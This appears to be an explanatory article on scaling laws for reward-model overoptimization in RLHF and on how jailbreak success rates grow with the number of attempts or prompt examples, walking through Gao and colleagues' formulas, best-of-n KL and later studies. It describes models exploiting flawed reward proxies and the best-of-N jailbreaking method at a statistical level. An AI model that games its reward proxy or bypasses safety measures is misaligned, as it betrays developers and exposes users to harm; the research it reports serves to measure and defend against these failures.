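# Smooth scaling laws for reward-model overoptimization and jailbreak attack budgets

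## Which quantities are at issue, and what makes a curve a scaling law?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a short formula, with a few constants fitted to data, that relates a model's performance to the amount of some resource. The best-known ones concern language models, the programs behind chatbots, and relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A smaller group concerns safety. One describes how the true quality of a model's answers changes as developers optimize the model against an imperfect measure of quality. Others describe how attackers' chances of getting forbidden answers out of a model grow as they make more attempts or put more examples in the prompt.

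### Training against a proxy

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The language model before this last step is called the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions, which here are the words of the answer.

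A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the average of −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made, and this penalizes a confident wrong prediction far more than a hesitant one. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,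 Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set zero at the average score of the initial policy.

The reward model is a proxy for what users of the finished system would want. It learns from a limited set of comparisons that labellers made in a controlled setting, and Lambert thinks that even a nearly perfect reward model correlates with real usefulness at best. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and continue to do so for answers longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps.

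This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was slightly narrower. He said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Both versions imply that a proxy becomes less reliable when it is optimized, but neither specifies how much optimization a given proxy can withstand, or whether quality then declines gradually or collapses.

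Overoptimization is the stage at which true quality falls as proxy reward rises. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may get high proxy scores even on fresh prompts while its answers get worse. Measuring this decline requires a score to treat as the truth. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead, and its score is called the gold reward.

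### Measuring how far a model has moved

The horizontal axis of the gold-reward curves measures how much optimization has taken place, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the initial policy. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of each possible answer's new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's new probability.

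Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and the initial policy gives each answer half the time. After optimization, the model says yes 90% of the time. The KL is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL would be zero if the model had not changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always said yes, which is the maximum for any shift towards yes in this example. Practitioners often call KL a "distance", which Lambert points out is loose. A true distance is the same in both directions, but swapping the two distributions here gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

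When a shift is small, KL grows with its square. Moving the share of yes from 50% to 55% gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving it from 50% to 60% gives 0.020. Gao and colleagues therefore write their formulas in terms of d, the square root of KL, which grows roughly in proportion to the shift.

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy involves no further training of the language model. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The standard formula for its KL is

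KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and the derivation is short. Give each answer a rank q between 0 and 1, the share of the initial policy's answers that score no higher. For one random answer, q is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. For the best of n, its probability density is n·q^(n−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density, which comes to ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln q, and the average of ln q is −1/n.

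The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in computation adds a little over 2 nats. At 5.91 nats, the selected answers are about 370 times as probable, in geometric mean, as they were under the initial policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which experimenters had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the n draws all differ, and the yes-or-no model shows the error that results when some repeat. If the proxy prefers yes, best-of-10 selection returns no only when all ten draws are no, which happens one time in 1,024. The true KL is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the true value is still just under ln 2, while the formula gives 5.91.

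The same proof shows that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ of one in a billion and n of 1,000, this bound is 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet the condition, but one-word answers and stock phrases that a model repeats almost verbatim do not.

Reinforcement learning, the other common method, changes the model itself in many small steps. It has no such formula, so researchers estimate KL by sampling answers and comparing their log-probabilities under the new and old models. Gao and colleagues describe KL as a resource, and found that reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-n selection for the same effect. Some of that KL may be unrelated to quality. For example, a model that switched from British to American spelling would increase its KL without becoming better or worse. KL is therefore a reasonable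 measure of optimization within one method, but a poor one for comparing different methods.

### Jailbreaks and attack success

A jailbreak is an input designed to bypass a model's safety measures so that the model answers a request it should refuse. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each attempt has three parts. An attacker produces a prompt, the model responds, and a judge, typically another model, decides whether the response counts as harmful. Models sample their answers at random, so the same request may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

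The attack success rate at N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer at least once within N attempts. It averages over requests that can differ enormously in how likely each attempt is to succeed. For example, if three requests have success chances of 50%, 10% and 0.1% on a single attempt, ASR@1 is 20%. With independent attempts, the rate rises to 55% at N = 10, 70% at N = 100 and 88% at N = 1,000, and nearly all the growth after N = 100 comes from the hardest request.

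An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, N. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. ASR also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reviewed flagged answers by hand and counted an answer as harmful if it held relevant information, even when incomplete, so a stricter rule would have lowered the whole curve.

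### Reading a power law

Many scaling laws are power laws, of the form y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, so a power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a value instead of adding to it. The constant a sets the line's height and the exponent b its steepness. If b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in x cuts y roughly in half, however large x already is.

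ASR@N cannot follow such a line, since it rises and can never pass 100%. Hughes and colleagues instead plotted −ln(ASR@N), which falls towards zero as success becomes certain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write the law in the same way in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, as −ln(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. With the invented values a = 2 and b = 0.3, the success rates are about 14%, 37%, 60% and 78% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

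Large differences can be hard to see on a logarithmic plot. In the invented example, an attacker needs about 200,000 attempts to reach 95%. If b were 0.35 instead of 0.30, a difference that a few noisy points could easily hide, the attacker would need about 35,000.

The term "scaling law" also covers formulas that are not power laws. Gold reward rises and then falls, which no power law does. The formulas for it have two coefficients, alpha for the initial gain and beta for the later loss.

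### What the budgets buy

Three budgets appear on the horizontal axes. The one not yet introduced is the number of shots, which are worked examples placed in the prompt before the real request. The curve for shots usually plots negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular response.

| Budget | What stays fixed | What the curve tracks |
|---|---|---|
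| KL from the initial policy, in nats | the proxy reward model and the initial policy | gold reward |
| Attempts (N) | the attacked model and the method of attack | −ln(ASR@N) |
| Shots (m) | the attacked model | negative log-likelihood of the harmful response |

The middle column shows how these curves differ from the familiar scaling laws for model training, where each point is a separately trained model and moving right means training a bigger one. Moving right on a jailbreak curve means attacking the same model more times, and on a gold-reward curve it means optimizing harder against the same proxy. A new model or proxy has a new curve, and we can't predict where it will lie from the smoothness of the old one. For instance, Hughes and colleagues' curves describe particular models from 2024, and successors with different safeguards need to be measured separately.

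### Fit, forecast and transfer

People who announce a scaling law may mean that a formula fits the data in hand, that it predicts data nobody has yet collected, or that one can work out its constants in advance for a new model. Papers often use "law" for all three claims without distinguishing them, although each needs different evidence. The corresponding tests can be called "fit", "forecast" and "transfer".

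Fit is the easiest test to pass. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) measures it by how close the points lie to the fitted line. The paper rightly separates this from the error on larger runs, because the curve that fits best may not predict best. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, fitted power laws to the error rate of an image classifier as its training data grew. Curves with values of b from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided. The curve with b = 0.24 fit the data best, but the one with b = 0.40 best predicted the error rate for larger amounts of data.

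Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in *Ambiguous Fits*. On artificial data, they found two formulas with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible whose estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the range of the data. On four real sets of training runs, formulas that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Those four cases used a law with five constants. A law with two constants leaves less room for such disagreement, though the invented jailbreak case shows that it leaves some. For jailbreaks, it is also disputed whether a power law fits the data well, since *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success does not follow a clean power law in N.

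A fitted power law summarizes a regime but does not identify the mechanism behind it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

Forecasting is the test that matters in practice, so the held-out data must lie beyond the range of the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that hiding a random fifth of the points tests little more than interpolation, since each hidden point lies among visible ones. Gao and colleagues tested extrapolation by choosing their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then running the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast success rates at the end of their runs, up to 10,000 attempts, and missed by 4.6 percentage points on average.

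Transfer is the most demanding requirement, and it is what a developer would want before releasing a model that nobody has yet attacked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, alpha and beta mostly changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which let them predict the peak gold reward for different sizes of proxy. The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models while a varied widely. Feng and colleagues hold that the slope varies substantially with the attack, the model and the judge, that it is not known beforehand, and that the fitted values are specific to the chosen set of requests. Part of the difference may be because Hughes and colleagues mainly used one style of attack, while Feng and colleagues compared several. Even if b were universal, a developer would still need a good estimate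 of a to make a forecast. With b = 0.3, doubling a multiplies the attempts needed for any given success rate by about ten.

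## How does true quality change as a model is optimized against a fixed reward model?

True quality first rises and then falls. OpenAI researchers observed this with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before anyone had a formula for it. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. They optimized a series of models to different degrees and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people's preferences fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

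A few such points can show a rise and a fall, but fitting a formula takes many more. Gao and colleagues could collect that many because their gold reward came from a model. Their experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, so the numbers are out of date, but later work on the subject still starts from their two formulas.

### The experiment

The setting came from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The prompts were instructions for many kinds of language tasks. Each initial policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that the researchers had first trained on human-written answers.

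To create the comparisons, Gao and colleagues had a policy generate pairs of answers to the same prompts. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on real human choices, scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 artificial comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold reward, which was not used in the optimization. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these did little better than guessing and did not fit the trend.

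Besides setting zero at the initial policy's average, the researchers divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation. The proxies were trained on labels that didn't indicate uncertainty, so their scores implied too much confidence, and the researchers rescaled them after the experiments to correct this. Rescaling doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

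OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how to estimate the gold reward of best-of-n selection without generating fresh answers for each value of n. The method generates one large pool of answers, finds the answer with the highest proxy score in every possible subset of size n, and averages the gold scores of those answers. For example, a pool of four answers contains six possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score is selected in three of them, the second-highest in two, the third in one and the lowest in none. The estimated gold reward for best-of-2 is therefore the average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same four answers also give estimates for n = 3 and n = 4.

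For reinforcement learning, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time. The model writes a batch of answers and the proxy scores them. PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others, while limiting how much one update can change the model. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The proxy stays the same throughout, whereas in practice developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it.

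### Two formulas

With d as the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows

R = d(alpha − beta·d) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(alpha − beta·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients differ between the two cases and also depend on the proxy. Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and gold scores for answers to a single prompt fluctuate much more.

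The first formula is a parabola in d, which equals alpha·√KL − beta·KL. The square-root term dominates at first, so the first nat of KL brings more gold reward than the second. The loss term, beta·KL, grows in proportion to KL and eventually exceeds the gain. In the second formula, the loss term is proportional to d·ln d, which grows more slowly than d squared, so gold reward declines more gradually under reinforcement learning.

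Alpha means something slightly different in each formula. For best-of-n, it is the curve's initial slope, in gold reward per unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it is the gold reward at 1 nat, because ln 1 is zero and the formula reduces to R = alpha.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the parabola as the law for reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues fitted it to best-of-n selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic form also fits well beyond PPO, for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

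### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is alpha − 2·beta·d, which is zero at d = alpha/(2·beta). Putting this value back into the formula gives the height:

R = alpha/(2·beta) × (alpha − alpha/2) = alpha²/(4·beta)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is alpha − beta·ln d − beta. It is zero when ln d = alpha/beta − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(alpha/beta − 1). At that point the bracket alpha − beta·ln d equals beta, so the height is beta times d.

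| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(alpha − beta·d) | d(alpha − beta·ln d) |
| d at the peak | alpha/(2·beta) | e^(alpha/beta − 1) |
| Height of the peak | alpha²/(4·beta) | beta·e^(alpha/beta − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | alpha/beta | e^(alpha/beta) |

The caption to the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores for best-of-n mistakenly gives the maximum as alpha/(2·beta), which is the value of d at the peak. The maximum score is alpha²/(4·beta).

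Suppose alpha is 1 and beta is 0.25, values invented to make the arithmetic easy. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes an n of about 147. (The formula in the caption would give a peak of 2.) The gain is back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

| n | KL in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
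| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Sampling ten answers already achieves over four-fifths of the possible gain. The curve is then nearly flat over a wide range of n, and a developer who chose n = 1,000 instead of 147 would lose only 5% of the gain while generating almost seven times as many answers. Losing all of the gain would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so for a proxy like this one, best-of-n selection would require too much compute to be practical long before it became very harmful.

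Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, because further training steps can keep moving the model away from the initial policy. With alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5 in the second formula, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats, and returns to its starting value at about 55 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the second KL value is always e² (about 7.4) times the first, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

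The reinforcement-learning peak is also much more sensitive to the coefficients, because its KL depends exponentially on alpha/beta. If a better proxy had a beta 20% lower, the peak in the best-of-n example would move from 4 to 6.25 nats and its reward would rise by 25%. In the reinforcement-learning example, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20 nats and its reward would rise by 32%. A small error in beta therefore causes a large error in the predicted KL at which training should stop, but a smaller error in the predicted reward at that point.

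### A forecast made in advance

Gao and colleagues say they chose their formulas by experimenting with the curves they had. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they fixed it before extending the experiment from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. In the paper's chart, the later points lie close to a curve fitted only to the earlier ones.

The formula depends on d, which increased by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, when the number of answers increased sixtyfold. The new data could still have shown that gold reward levels off instead of declining. In the invented example, a rival formula in which gold reward levels off at its peak would differ from the parabola by only 0.05 at n = 1,000, which noise could hide, but by 0.34 at n = 60,000.

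The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and extended the curve over the later part. This tests the coefficients, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula, so only the best-of-n result was predicted in advance.

### Larger proxies

Gao and colleagues varied only the proxy's size, keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 90,000 training comparisons the same. Beta fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both optimization methods, so more optimization was possible before gold reward declined. For best-of-n, alpha also changed smoothly. The trends were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in proxy size changed a coefficient by about the same amount.

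For reinforcement learning, a single value of alpha fit every proxy. Since alpha is the gold reward at 1 nat, the fitted curves for small and large proxies all pass through the same point there. A proxy's size matters only past 1 nat, where a lower beta means a higher curve and a later peak.

The forecast of the peak is the paper's most useful result for a developer deciding whether a bigger reward model is worth its cost. It is most reliable for sizes between those in the experiment. At the lower end, the two excluded proxies had already departed from the trend. At the upper end, beta falls by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in size. If this trend continued, beta would eventually reach zero, and neither formula would have a peak. Either the trend bends before then or overoptimization disappears at some finite size, and the data provide no evidence for the second possibility.

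The experimental design may also exaggerate the benefit of a larger proxy. In the 2023 ICML version of their paper, Gao and colleagues added that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters. Part of the fall in beta could therefore come from larger proxies being more like the gold model, which would not happen if people were the judges.

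### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy with 12 million parameters, and found that more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization. The coefficients did not change with the amount of data as cleanly as they had with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues give no formula for them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later proposed a law for the amount of data.

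With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Average loss on test data was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons, barely better than the 0.693 (−ln 0.5) expected from guessing, and fell to 0.655 with 8,000.

The proxies needed more distinct comparisons, not just more training steps. The researchers tested this by training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many steps as training once on 8,000 different ones. The penalty was 0.684, and gold reward after optimization did not improve.

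Larger proxies improved faster past the threshold but didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to reach it. This is surprising because larger models usually learn more from each example. The researchers reported that the result contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI and might be an artefact of their set-up. The figure of 2,000 comparisons is therefore specific to these models and prompts and is a poor guide to how many another project needs.

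"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also raises the possibility that a proxy's robustness to optimization depends only on its loss on held-out comparisons. A small proxy trained on plenty of data would then withstand optimization as well as a large proxy trained on less data, provided their losses were equal. The results give weak support to this idea. If it held generally, developers could judge a proxy's robustness before any optimization, using a test that takes little compute.

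### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a larger, more capable policy finds the proxy's mistakes sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

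This result rests on only two policies, which differ in size by a factor of five. The paper calls its exploration brief and allows that testing more sizes could reveal a trend. The result would be reassuring if it held in general, because policies keep getting larger.

In at least one newer experiment, however, larger policies peaked earlier in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, with other models judging which of two stories was better. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Under such a judge, quality according to a separate reference model peaked around step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and around step 320 for one with 4 billion. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The larger policies may have found the judge's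 weaknesses sooner. This result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL rather than training steps. A large policy that moves further from its starting point with each step could peak after fewer steps but at the usual KL.

A single KL limit also does not suit every policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training Pythia models, a family of open models, on an objective that encourages varied output but does not penalize moving away from the initial policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at KL values that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. Because the middle-sized model was the one that failed, the failure is hard to attribute to size alone.

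### Penalizing KL

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty, KL multiplied by a chosen weight, from the proxy reward. Moving the model further then raises the penalized reward only if the extra proxy reward exceeds the extra penalty, and training settles where the two are equal. Lambert describes this penalty as still the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026.

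Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a heavier penalty, training settled at a lower KL, but gold reward followed the same curve against KL for every weight. The penalty therefore acted as a form of early stopping in this experiment. As Gao and colleagues explained on LessWrong, training without a penalty could reach any point on the curve if stopped at the right moment.

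At the same KL, runs with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without one but no more gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The penalized models had evidently learned something different that raised only the proxy score. The authors had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach a given KL and that something odd happens in those steps. Because of the wider gap, they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

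They also said this finding was sensitive to training settings and that they trusted it less than the rest of the paper. PPO already limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't identify.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and deliberately made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. With a single proxy, a penalty could prevent overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. This fits the idea that the penalty works like a crude form of early stopping, since a weight large enough to prevent the decline in gold reward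 may also stop the model from reaching its peak.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty limits how far the model can follow a flawed proxy but does not fix the flaw. It also notes that some recent large training runs succeed without an explicit penalty. One run it cites used rewards from fixed rules to train a model to reason, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

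### Different methods spend KL differently

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to reach peak true quality and to fall from it.

Their intuition for the difference is that best-of-n selection searches among answers the initial policy already gives, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the model the last step produced, so the changes build on one another. KL grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew about in proportion to the number of steps.

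OpenAI estimated that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same KL. The same KL doesn't necessarily mean the same quality, however. Best-of-n improves more per nat when the KL is small, while reinforcement learning takes less compute to reach a large KL.

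Proxy reward is a better common scale because both methods optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. A developer who compared the methods only at low proxy reward would therefore choose best-of-n, despite its lower peak.

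### Where the formulas fall short

Outside an experiment there is no gold model, and the proxy's score is the only one that developers can watch continuously. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for that score. Proxy reward looks almost linear in d, but for best-of-n it bends slightly, enough to make a linear fit poor. When they fitted the gold-reward formulas to proxy scores instead, the extrapolations were too low at high KL. The law therefore describes gold reward better than it describes the proxy reward that developers can see. Developers also can't tell from a rising proxy score whether true quality has peaked, so they still need an independent measure of quality to locate the peak.

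Near d = 0, the reinforcement-learning formula is certainly wrong. Its slope, alpha − beta − beta·ln d, grows without limit as d shrinks, so the first tiny change to the model would add infinite gold reward per unit of d. The formula also ranks the proxies incorrectly there. Below 1 nat, ln d is negative, so a higher beta raises the predicted gold reward, and with alpha equal for all proxies, the smallest and worst proxy gets the highest prediction.

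"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges the infinite slope at zero and tests two alternatives. Using ln(1 + d) in place of ln d makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse to high KL. The second alternative was d(alpha − beta·d^c), where c is a third constant. The best fits had a small c, for which d^c is approximately 1 + c·ln d. Substituting this gives the logarithmic formula again with different coefficients, so the extra constant added very little. The paper keeps the original logarithmic formula, which is reasonable except within the first fraction of a nat.

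The formulas must also fail at large d. Both predict that gold reward falls without limit as d grows, but when answer length is limited, gold reward can't fall below the score of the worst possible answer.

The most serious limitation is that the gold score comes from a model. The experiment measures how much quality, as scored by the gold model, is lost by optimizing a learned copy of it. Gao and colleagues distinguish this loss from the mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. If a labeller prefers an answer that looks right but isn't, even a perfect copy of the labeller's judgement would be a flawed target. They think this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying good goals for AI systems, and their curves do not measure it.

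The artificial judge was also unusually easy to learn from. Its labels were always consistent, whereas Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. It also had the same architecture as the proxies, so judge and proxy may have made some of the same errors. The rise and fall also occurred with human judges in the 2020 summarization work, so the artificial judge probably did not cause the basic shape. That work did not test whether human preference follows either formula, or whether the coefficients would change as smoothly with proxy size.

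The policies in these experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might not hold once models could do so, and advised caution in extrapolating them.

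## Does the same curve appear with other training methods, newer models and more preference data?

True quality also rises and then falls with other training methods and newer models. The two formulas are less well tested than this general shape, because most later experiments plotted quality against KL without estimating alpha and beta.

### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the language model on people's choices directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty with some weight w. The policy that does this best has a known form. It multiplies the initial policy's probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives

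r = w·ln(new probability / initial probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from another's. Any language model therefore has an implicit reward for each answer, and training that reward to match people's choices also changes the model's answers.

The smaller the weight w, the more training has to change the model's probabilities to fit the same preference. Suppose training has doubled the probability of a preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, so their ratio has grown fourfold. The predicted chance that a person would pick the preferred answer is then 80% with w = 1, but only 53% with w = 0.1. To reach 80% with w = 0.1, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about a million.

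In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, which aim for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards instead of an ever larger one. They ran each algorithm with seven values of w. Instead of a gold reward model's score, they used each model's win rate, the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

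As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three algorithms. With the loosest limits on KL, the win rate peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then declined while KL kept growing. Training used each comparison only once, so repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement-learning formula, d(alpha − beta·ln d), to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right. Win rates are also an awkward substitute for gold reward because they can't fall below zero, while both formulas fall without limit. The researchers tested only the fit and did not forecast points beyond the fitted range.

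Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues' policies. At the same w, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL, and its performance started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under IPO. The two results may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies withstand more optimization.

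Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a term that discourages long answers. This changed the win rate at each KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL, perhaps more than before, and at low KL the length-corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They also measured how well length alone accounts for the implicit reward, and found that it accounted for more in smaller models and in models with tighter KL limits. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features of the data.

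More surprisingly, for DPO and SLiC, both the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting people's choices had little or no relation to the win rate. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons determines its robustness, and this result counts against that idea. Coste and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary reward models. Of five proxies that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so a trend over a wider range is still possible, but a developer could not have used them to choose among these five.

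Overoptimization is usually explained by the policy starting to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Direct alignment generates no answers during training, so Rafailov and colleagues looked for another cause and found that the comparisons constrain the model too little. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely at first. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a model that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on C, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three algorithms moved much of the probability to sequences absent from the data.

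### More comparisons

Aouad and colleagues proposed their law for the amount of preference data in September 2026 and tested it with much newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and builds on Meta's Llama 3.3. The proxies build on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Unlike in the original experiment, the gold model and the proxies therefore come from different model families.

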